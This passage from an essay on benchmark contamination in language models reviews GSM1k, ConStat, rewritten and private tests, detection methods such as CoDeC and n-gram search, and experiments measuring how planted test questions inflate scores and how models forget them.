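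Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on test questions or reworded versions of them. They trained on only half of each benchmark, so the gap between a model's scores on the two halves showed the true excess. Using new questions, ConStat detected 98% of the models, and its estimates tracked the true excess closely (r² = 0.94). The best of the older methods, which look for signs of memorized text, detected 71%, even with help that an outsider wouldn't have.

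The excess is always relative to the reference models, though. If all of them had seen GSM8K and gained 5 points, a model that also gained 5 would show no excess. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. But relative scores don't show whether a model can do arithmetic reliably.

### GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI took the more expensive approach of having people write a new version of GSM8K. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written without language models. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Of the 2,108 problems they wrote, 1,375 passed the checks. The researchers then discarded 170 of these because the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and large numbers are harder for models.

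The researchers checked in several ways whether GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, as did Mistral Large, the strongest of Mistral's models. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of its models, so Zhang and colleagues think that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. Even the models with inflated scores weren't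 just reciting answers, since Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

Questions stay new only for a while. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and held some problems in reserve in case the benchmark leaked through the commercial models they tested. They promised to publish it by June 2025.

### The same test on current models

Grade-school arithmetic is too easy for today's best models, and the recent rewritten tests are mostly about programming. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE's tasks are new, and its developers never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. Epoch AI notes that this should limit contamination.

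By October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo had published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison on two new Chinese models.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
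| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

These drops, on a benchmark designed to resist contamination, are larger than any on GSM1k. There is separate evidence that Kimi-K3.1-Pro has memorized tests. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers work at a computer's command line, an automatic judge found that the model's output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor.

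But the replication has no checks on difficulty like GSM1k's, so the altered tasks may simply be harder. Both models drop by about 15 points, which is also what one would expect if the tasks were harder. The drops differ by only 2.5 points, which is well within chance for 89 tasks, and Kimi stays ahead on both sets. ConStat's correction could help, but it needs a range of reference models that nobody suspects of having trained on DeepSWE.

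*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) is more encouraging about new questions. It describes a system that generates questions on machine learning and finance. The researchers tested whether models had already seen the questions by having them guess a missing answer option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded far less often on the generated questions than on three existing benchmarks. This suggests the generated questions were new to the models, but it doesn't measure how much the old scores were inflated.

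### How large a drop counts

Someone who rejects scores that don't carry over to new questions still has to decide how big a drop to allow. ConStat's definition of contamination includes a threshold for this, δ, and a model counts as contaminated only if its excess is larger than δ. Dekoninck and colleagues write that δ "can be chosen freely", and they set it to zero in their experiments.

Using new questions of the same kind, with δ set to zero, they found four significant cases among their reference models. The last column gives the lowest excess compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

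| Model and benchmark | Score | Estimated excess | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b, GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70b, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 69.0% | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 Instruct 70b, HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7b, HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 | 1.3 |

If δ were 2 points, only the top two would still count at that confidence level. At 4 points only Mistral-7b on GSM8K would, and at 5 points none would, even though the best estimate for Mistral-7b is over 8 points. The verdict therefore also depends on who has the burden of proof. Mistral-7b keeps its score if a critic has to prove that the excess is above 5 points, but loses it if the developer has to prove that the excess is below 5.

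Like Xiao and Cheng's 5-point limit, this threshold is at least measured in score points, so one can compare it directly with the tolerable error.

However, small thresholds are expensive to enforce. Suppose a model gets about 80% right on each of two separate sets of 1,200 questions, about the size of GSM1k. Chance alone can make the two scores differ by about 3 points either way. Reducing that difference to 1 point would take roughly 12,300 questions per set. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* reports that the 448 questions of GPQA cost more than $120,000 to produce, or about $270 each. At that price, 12,300 new questions would cost about $3.3 million.

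### Whether the new questions are equally hard

A drop proves inflation only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorization could explain the GSM1k results, but imperfect matching, or new problems that are harder in some way nobody measured, could explain them equally well. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two sets are highly similar but not identical, and Dekoninck and colleagues criticise them for not including a statistical test. But the human results and the Claude models' slightly better scores on GSM1k make greater difficulty an unlikely explanation.

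GSM-Symbolic, a less successful example, consists of 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. All 25 models its developers tested did worse on the variants, which the developers took as a sign that the models couldn't really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models. After accounting for the fact that variants of the same question aren't independent, they found a statistically significant change for only 8. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the developers had reported. When they adjusted for this, half of those 8 changes were no longer significant.

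Evaluators could require evidence that a new question set is equivalent to the original before using it. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) does this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The researchers accept a rewritten set only if none of four statistical tests distinguishes it from the original. They then used their set to measure score inflation in 20 models. The rule is sensible, but the tests are less likely to detect a difference when there are fewer questions, so a small, badly matched set could pass.

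### Rewriting questions automatically

Since new benchmarks cost so much, researchers have tried to get the same protection by altering old ones with software. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* tested 20 ways of doing this. The team screened 14 models with three detection methods and kept 10 that showed no sign of having seen any of five benchmarks. They then trained each of the 10 on each benchmark and compared its answers before and after the training.

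They wanted an altered benchmark to have high fidelity and high resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions for which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and altered versions. Resistance is the share of altered questions for which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals. Here are some averages for MMLU after intensive training.

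| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Six changes combined | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| New question that requires analysis | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Replacing words with synonyms added almost no resistance to contamination. The changes that added the most also turned the benchmark into a different test. For example, one method took a question that asked for the products of a chemical reaction and made it ask for a comparison of that reaction with others of the same type. Another added "in the United States" to a question about the voting age, which made the original answer wrong. None of the 16 methods that were supposed to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than leaving the questions unchanged on all five benchmarks.

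The results were better on RepliQA, whose questions are about invented people and places. Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.60 to 0.96, with a fidelity of 0.96. Low fidelity also matters less for ConStat, which only compares average scores and corrects for difficulty. The experiment is strong evidence against paraphrasing a benchmark and treating the new score as clean, but it is much less informative about tests that people write from scratch, like GSM1k.

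### Private tests

Keeping the new questions secret is the other common safeguard. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the benchmarks, with no meaningful difference between public and private ones. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. They advise benchmark developers not to rely on secrecy alone.

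Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, which is too few to rule out a large difference. The study also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one time, not how quickly it became saturated. And to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, its measure replaces the number of questions with its square root, which can make saturation look high even when the top models clearly differ. If the best model gets 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 88%, the gap is 4.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the formula treats the benchmark as if it had 100 questions and rates it as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order of the 60 changed little.

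Saturation is different from contamination, because scores on a perfectly secret test will also bunch together if all the best models become good at it. The study gives reason to expect any replacement to saturate eventually, but not to think that secrecy fails to keep the answers out of training data. Harder questions may not help for long. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) traces much of the saturation in tests of AI agents to pass-or-fail marking, which a harder test would usually still use.

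The stronger argument against relying on secrecy comes from Angulo and colleagues, who classify contamination by what would stop it.

| Route | What reaches the model | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the question, in any wording | keeping the test private |
| Derivative | the document behind the question | control over sources, or questions that combine several |
| Temporal | the outcome the model is supposed to predict | questions still unresolved when training ended |
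| Distributional | the pattern the questions follow | altered or regenerated questions |
| Acquired | the answer, during the test itself | isolating the model and reading its logs |

Suppose doctors write a secret genetics test from published case reports. Even if the questions never leak, a model trained on the reports can recall the diagnoses. This invalidates the test as a measure of reasoning from symptoms, but not as a measure of medical knowledge. New questions also don't stop a model with web access from finding the answers during the test.

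Distributional contamination is the biggest problem for tests that rely on new questions. The GSM1k annotators imitated GSM8K as closely as they could, so a model that had learned only the pattern of GSM8K problems would do equally well on both. Spiesberger and colleagues showed how this could happen in an experiment with MuSR, where training on half of the benchmark raised accuracy on the unseen half as much as on the half used for training. ConStat would count that gain as genuine generalisation if the reference questions came from the same source.

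A different benchmark for the same skill might expose the problem, but the two tests may differ in other ways. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K. They didn't conclude that most of its GSM8K score was fake, because MathQA is multiple-choice and required an immediate answer, so Phi-2 couldn't work through the problems as it did on GSM8K.

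## Whether the rate can be measured

Writing new questions is expensive, and it is hard to show that they are as difficult as the old ones. Measuring a contamination rate would be cheaper, but a 2% limit can settle a dispute only if a developer and a critic who examine the same model get roughly the same percentage. Often they wouldn't, even with access to all the training data.

### Exact copies in open data

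*Infini-gram mini* indexes about 46 terabytes of web text and searches it for questions from 24 benchmarks. It takes every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word in each question, and calls the question "dirty" if at least 80% of those strings occur somewhere in the text.

This rule is demanding. The earlier 40-word example question contains 32 such strings, if single spaces separate its five-letter words. Suppose a web page reproduces the whole question but replaces one word in the middle. Nine of the 32 strings include the changed word, so only 72% match and the question doesn't count as dirty, even though anyone reading the page would say it was the same question.

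The strictness does keep false alarms down. The developers had a language model compare the dirty questions with the matching documents, and it classified only 1–3% as coincidental. In the same comparison, the correct answer was missing for 11% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline and 30% of those in a web crawl from January 2025. For reading tests such as SQuAD, the search covers only the passage, so a high rate may show only that the passage was in the training data, as it did for GPT-3.

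The rate also depends heavily on which text one searches. The developers publish updated figures in *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online list that covers several crawls by Common Crawl. These are some of the percentages:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-08 | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
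| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 33.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

GSM8K's contamination rate rose from 0.7% in one crawl to 74.2% in the next one listed, presumably because the later crawl picked up a copy of most of the test. Under a 2% limit, a developer who trained on the first crawl would pass and one who trained on the second would fail, even if they did everything else the same. None of these figures is the rate for an actual model, because developers combine and filter crawls before training. To measure that rate, they would have to search their own final data.

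In the HellaSwag row, the rate is practically zero everywhere, yet Meta's rule for Llama 2, which also used an 80% cut-off, marked 8% of the benchmark as dirty. The two searches covered different text, so the gap can't be attributed to the rules alone. Still, a critic and a developer could each cite a published figure and reach opposite conclusions.

### Duplicates in different words

Reworded questions are a bigger problem for any exact search. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) established that reworded questions exist in training data, that standard filters miss them, and that training on them raises scores on the benchmark questions they duplicate.

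Spiesberger and colleagues searched much more text, about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's public training data. This included all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the original pre-training data. They used an embedding model to convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content. They did the same with the test questions from MBPP and from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. For each question, they took 100 close matches from each training dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether they were semantic duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the matches that Flash had accepted.

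The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the CodeForces questions. Exact search had found no more than 1.8% of MBPP in any of the corpora in the table. The corpora differ, but no plausible difference between them would explain a gap that large. The researchers also ran the duplicates through published filters and standard baselines (seven for MBPP and five for CodeForces). Together, these filters and baselines removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

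The 76% depends on how many possible matches the researchers checked for each CodeForces question. If they had checked only the closest one, they would have reported 28%. They consider their figures lower bounds because they left out 99% of the pre-training data and the judge missed some duplicates they had found by hand.

The judge's mistakes could also inflate the contamination rate. In the same hand check, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates, and a question counts as contaminated if even one of its matches passes. With 100 matches per question and independent mistakes, an error rate of 1.4% would be enough to give 76% of the questions a false duplicate. The second check should have removed many of these mistakes, and the MBPP result is safe because about 40% of the sampled matches there were duplicates. For CodeForces, the 28% is the more cautious figure.

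Even the number of exact copies isn't settled. For ZebraLogic, one version of the paper puts it at 70% of the test set and another at "at least 49.5%".

To find out whether semantic duplicates matter, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on artificial ones. The largest gain was 22 points, on MuSR. This gain doesn't show how much duplicates inflated Olmo 3's published scores, because the search had found no MuSR duplicates, and for this experiment the model was trained only on duplicates of half the test.

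A more realistic experiment mixed 500 duplicates into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10–11 points higher on MuSR questions whose duplicates they hadn't seen than the same models trained without duplicates (13–19 points in the other version of the paper). The researchers chose four duplicates per question because they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. But murder mysteries like MuSR's are far less common than short Python exercises like MBPP's. Duplicating 125 questions at once also made 5% of the training data about a single benchmark. The experiment shows that semantic duplicates can inflate a score substantially, but it doesn't estimate the inflation for any released model.

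### Where paraphrase ends and study begins

Even if everyone agreed to count semantic duplicates, they would still have to agree on what one is. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This includes the same task in other words, a more general task, or a text that supplies the key insight.

One example is an MBPP question that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, which means turning a list of lists into a single list. The text counted as its duplicate is ordinary code that does this by a different method, with a short description of what it does. Any decent programming course covers the same exercise, so calling this contamination would also mean saying that a student who took the course had seen the exam.

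A test of common exercises can't show whether a model can solve unfamiliar ones. This matters if someone cites an MBPP score as evidence of general reasoning, but much less if they want to know whether a model can write short Python functions. The same training example can therefore be contamination for one use of a score and legitimate training data for another, and a single contamination rate can't reflect both.

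*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the boundary with the example of a mathematician who prepares for the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving all the past problems. The mathematician learns mathematics, but also learns that every assumption in an Olympiad problem is needed, that the statement to be proved is always true, and that the solution won't require advanced concepts. Knowing these things helps in the Olympiad but not in research, so a score that benefits from them overstates the mathematician's general ability.

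This suggests checking whether the gain carries over to a related test. Spiesberger and colleagues did this and got different results for different benchmarks. Training on duplicates of MuSR didn't help with True Detective, another set of mysteries. That fits the idea of narrow exam preparation, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on True Detective to begin with. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, while training on exact copies of MBPP questions didn't raise it.

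MBPP, which has a contamination rate of 100%, is also the benchmark where learning from duplicates looks most like learning to program. Similar topics alone don't explain the gain, because training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed either score. Any threshold below 100% would reject MBPP scores and so treat a model's useful practice as cheating. I would give more weight to whether the gain transfers than to the number of duplicates, and testing that requires an experiment rather than a search of the training data.

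### Inferring exposure from a model's behaviour

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to work out what a model has seen from how it behaves. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers and describes three common approaches.

A language model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. Text it has trained on should get higher probabilities, so a detector flags questions with unusually high ones. A popular variant, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of only the least likely words, on the theory that unseen text contains more words the model rates as very unlikely. But simple or formulaic text also gets high probabilities, even if the model never trained on it.

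**Question order.** A model trained on a benchmark's published file may assign a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in a shuffled one. This difference can show that the model trained on the file, but not how many of the questions it trained on. The method won't work if the questions came one at a time from scattered web pages.

If a model is given part of a benchmark question and can recite the rest, that is fairly convincing evidence that it has seen the question. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because models usually need to see a text repeatedly before they can recite it.

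Fu and colleagues tested detectors based on word probabilities, memorized words and the model's certainty about the next word. They used texts known to be in four models' training data and similar texts that weren't. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a seen text as more likely to be training data than an unseen one, so random guessing would score 50%. Average scores ranged from 49% to 53% on pre-training data and from 52% to 74% on fine-tuning data, where one detector reached 99% on a medical dataset.

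They then compared seen and unseen texts from different fields. The results depended mainly on which field had the more predictable text, and very little on which texts the model had seen. A detector like this could miss contamination in a benchmark of difficult questions and flag a clean benchmark of easy ones.

Contamination doesn't seem to be any easier to detect in mathematics. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, collected 50 problems from a public training corpus and 50 that weren't in it, then tried six families of detector on four models trained on that corpus. The best was right 56% of the time, and none was significantly better than guessing. The final test used only 30 problems, so it could have missed a modest ability to detect contamination, but a detector good enough to enforce a 2% limit would have done clearly better than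 guessing.

Contamination is also harder to detect when it enters during reinforcement learning, the stage at which ZebraLogic got into Olmo 3's data. This stage rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to predict the text of the question. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors based on word probabilities often did no better than guessing on contamination from this stage. The paper's own method, Self-Critique, reached 70% on one model and 64% on another, by the same measure that Fu and colleagues used.

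### CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues proposed a more promising method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It measures a model's confidence in the text of a test question, then adds another question from the same benchmark before it and measures again. The extra question usually raises confidence if the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, because it reveals the format and style. If the model was trained on the benchmark, the extra question adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorized. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions on which confidence falls.

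CoDeC reached 99.9% by the measure above in separating datasets that models had trained on from datasets they hadn't, compared with 76–90% for the older methods. A sample of 100 questions was enough for a stable CoDeC score, and fine-tuning a model on a dataset pushed the score above 90%.

A CoDeC score is a percentage, but it isn't a contamination rate. An untrained model scores about 50%, and some unseen datasets score as high as 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. They point out that a high score doesn't prove the benchmark was in the training data, because training on closely related material also raises the score. When they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, it also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They found that adding labels or changing the spacing lowered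 the scores of datasets the models had trained on.

The near-perfect result came from comparing different datasets, such as parts of the Pile with newer benchmarks and news. Judging a benchmark score often requires distinguishing between parts of the same dataset, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's practice questions but not on its test questions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested whether CoDeC could tell training text from held-out text in the same dataset. On four parts of the Pile, it flagged both for every model, so it was right half the time.

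CoDeC also made errors on OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model whose training data included GSM8K's practice questions but not its test questions. It failed to flag the practice questions for the two larger versions and wrongly flagged the test questions for the two smaller ones.

LLM Dataset Inference, an older method, did better on the Pile, with 28 correct results out of 32. It compares the suspect questions with a reference set known to be absent from the model's training data, and the two sets must otherwise be alike. Benchmarks rarely come with such a set. When Zarzecki and colleagues used the test questions as the reference, the method wrongly flagged all three versions of OLMo 2 as trained on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP. Across three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

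### From detection to a percentage

A percentage rule needs more than a reliable yes or no. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* explains why the rate itself is so hard to recover from a model's behaviour. Suppose a detector gives each question a score, and the benchmark's average is a mixture of the averages for seen and unseen questions. Then:

contamination rate = (benchmark average − unseen average) / (seen average − unseen average)

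If a model averages 0.55 on a benchmark and 0.50 on the questions it has not seen, the contamination rate depends on its average on the questions it has seen. The rate is 50% if that average is 0.60, but only 10% if it is 1.00. An outsider can measure the 0.55 but generally lacks the matched sets of seen and unseen questions needed to measure the other two averages, and so cannot tell which rate is correct without further assumptions.

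Even with those sets, low rates take a lot of questions to detect. If *r* is the contamination rate and *e* is the gap between the seen and unseen averages in standard deviations, the paper's approximate formula for the number of questions is:

(2.486 / (*r* × *e*))²

If the gap is one standard deviation, an audit needs about 620 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a contamination rate of 10%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rate of 2% requires about 15,500 questions, which is more than MMLU has. The formula behind these figures was too optimistic in all nine valid tests at small sample sizes, so a real audit may need more.

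Proving that the rate is above some minimum is even harder. The paper includes a method that does this with few assumptions, but it never produced a minimum above zero with 512 questions. Certifying that 10–20% of a benchmark was exposed would have taken roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions in each comparison group, and GPQA has only 448 questions. Finding no contamination on a benchmark of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the rate is under 2%.

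### Answers found during the test

Some models can also search the web while they take a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number, pages that reveal some of the question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its correct answer. At the third level, the model only has to copy the answer, but its contamination rate could still be zero because that rate covers only the training data.

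## How much a seen question adds to the score

Inflation depends on both the contamination rate and the exposure gain, which is how much having seen a question adds to the score. Researchers can't measure the gain from a finished model alone, because they would need to know how it would have scored on the same questions without having seen them. Instead, they train their own models with some test questions in the training data and others left out, and compare the scores.

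Four copies of a question raise accuracy by 15 points in some experiments, while 144 copies have no measurable effect in others. Much of the difference comes from how much other text the model trained on and when the copies appeared in training.

### Planting questions in multiple-choice tests

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and kept 10,000 of them out of the training data. They divided others into groups and inserted each question, with its correct answer, at random places in the training text 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. (The paper also gives the third number as 36.)

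Every group had the same mix of benchmarks, so the groups should be equally hard. Accuracy on a planted group minus accuracy on the held-out group therefore directly measures the exposure gain, without the difficulty problem that affects clean subsets. The researchers also removed thousands of near-duplicate questions, since a planted question could otherwise reveal the answer to a held-out one. This seems to have worked, because a model that got over 97% on questions it had seen many times scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, close to the 41.9% scored by a model that had seen none of the questions.

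The gain depends on how long a model trains relative to its size. The usual yardstick is the Chinchilla scaling law, under which a given amount of computing power produces the best model when training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this compute-optimal training. For a model with 124 million parameters, that is about 2.5 billion tokens. Bordt and colleagues use this amount as a unit, so 5 billion tokens is two Chinchillas for that model.

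The table shows the accuracy of models that trained for one Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

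Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. One copy of 10,000 questions is only about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of what the 774-million-parameter model was trained on. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy result that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. They left single copies out of the main experiment because the differences tended to be too small to distinguish from chance.

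Larger models gain more only when there are few copies. With 144 copies, the smallest model gained 54 points and the largest 43, because all four models ended up at about 96% and the largest had started higher. This ceiling effect qualifies ConTAM's finding that larger models benefit more from contamination.

### How models forget

Longer training on other text reduces the gain from having seen a question. Bordt and colleagues spread 12 copies of each question through their smallest model's training data. The gain was 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but they couldn't detect a gain at 15 times the optimal amount.

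In another experiment, they inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla and continued training on fresh text. After one more Chinchilla, the model still did better on every planted group than on questions it hadn't seen. After five more, it did no better on any of them, including the questions it had seen 144 times.

This result is the basis for the claim that a model can forget 144 copies if it trains for more than five Chinchillas, but it applies to copies that appear only early in training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread the copies evenly through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which lasted seven Chinchillas. Four copies added about 1 point to the score, and 144 copies added 19. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so copies of a leaked question will tend to appear throughout training, as they did in this experiment.

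The later training text also has to be new for the advantage to disappear. When Bordt and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the planted questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

To test whether larger models also forget, the same study added four copies each of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. The gain fell to about 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA and was no longer significant on the other two benchmarks. A version with about a sixth as many parameters needed about a sixth as much text to forget, so the amount of new text required seems to grow in proportion to model size.

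Part of the explanation is mechanical. At each training step, a setting called weight decay shrinks all the model's parameters slightly, which also shrinks whatever earlier steps contributed to them. If γ is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ the weight decay, the share of a step's contribution that remains after *T* further steps is:

remaining share = (1 − γλ)<sup>*T*</sup>

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training step's update remains in the model's weights after 100,000 more steps. This formula is only a rough guide, because an early step also influences the steps that follow it. In the experiments, models forgot faster than it predicts. Using the formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

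A leaked question could still matter in the remaining 90% of Llama 3's training data. The largest models also tend to train for fewer Chinchillas than smaller ones. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than ten Chinchillas for the 70-billion-parameter version but fewer than two for the 405-billion one. Meta estimated a gain of 8.1 points on PIQA for the largest version. That estimate may partly reflect easier questions, but the forgetting experiments are no reason to dismiss it.

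### Answers the model has to write

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems where the model writes out its answer. They planted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test, with worked solutions, in the training data. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters and were trained on the Chinchilla compute-optimal amount of data. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, which is a cleaner design than planting several groups of questions in one model's training data, but the compute this required kept the models small.

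With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near the baseline, which for models this small is practically zero. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the ceiling. None of this improvement was mathematical ability. The researchers reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and separately changed the numbers without changing the wording. On both versions, the scores they published were 0.04% or lower, however many copies the model had seen. (This differs from the results for semantic duplicates, which raised scores on differently worded questions, but in a much larger model that could already solve some of them.)

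Ten copies of the test may barely change the score, but even one has a measurable effect on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. They estimated the lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited computing power if it were never trained on the test. Almost all the models trained on a single copy had a loss below that limit. The estimate is an extrapolation from five small models, so the exact limit is doubtful, but one copy clearly had an effect that the accuracy figures didn't show.

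A model can find a solution more predictable and still fail to reproduce it, because a written solution gives it so many chances to go wrong. If it has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the chance of a mistake usually falls as the solution goes on, since there is more text to jog the model's memory. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token *t* as:

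loss at token *t* ≈ *E* + *A* × *t*<sup>−α</sup>

*E* is the part of the loss that never goes away, *A* is the size of the part that shrinks, and α is how fast that part shrinks. If *E* is well above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If *E* is close to zero and α is greater than 1, mistakes become rare so quickly that length hardly affects this chance. Only the heavily contaminated models reached this state.

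The benefit also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. Scores changed little at temperatures up to about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of some heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

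Schaeffer and colleagues call a high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason, but that seems too optimistic for current models. The models they tested couldn't do the mathematics, so they had to recite a whole solution to get a problem right. A stronger model can work through most of a problem and recall only the final answer or one useful detail, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django parameter. A long solution or a high temperature would hinder that much less.

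### The test's share of the training text

A hundred copies of MATH can therefore take one model close to a perfect score and might do nothing for another. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu et al., 2025) proposes that the difference depends on a model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and its incentive to memorize. The incentive is how much memorizing the test would reduce the model's loss on its training data as a whole, which depends on the test's share of that data. The paper calls this share the dose and the effect on the score the response.

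The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so the same number of copies can be a very different dose.

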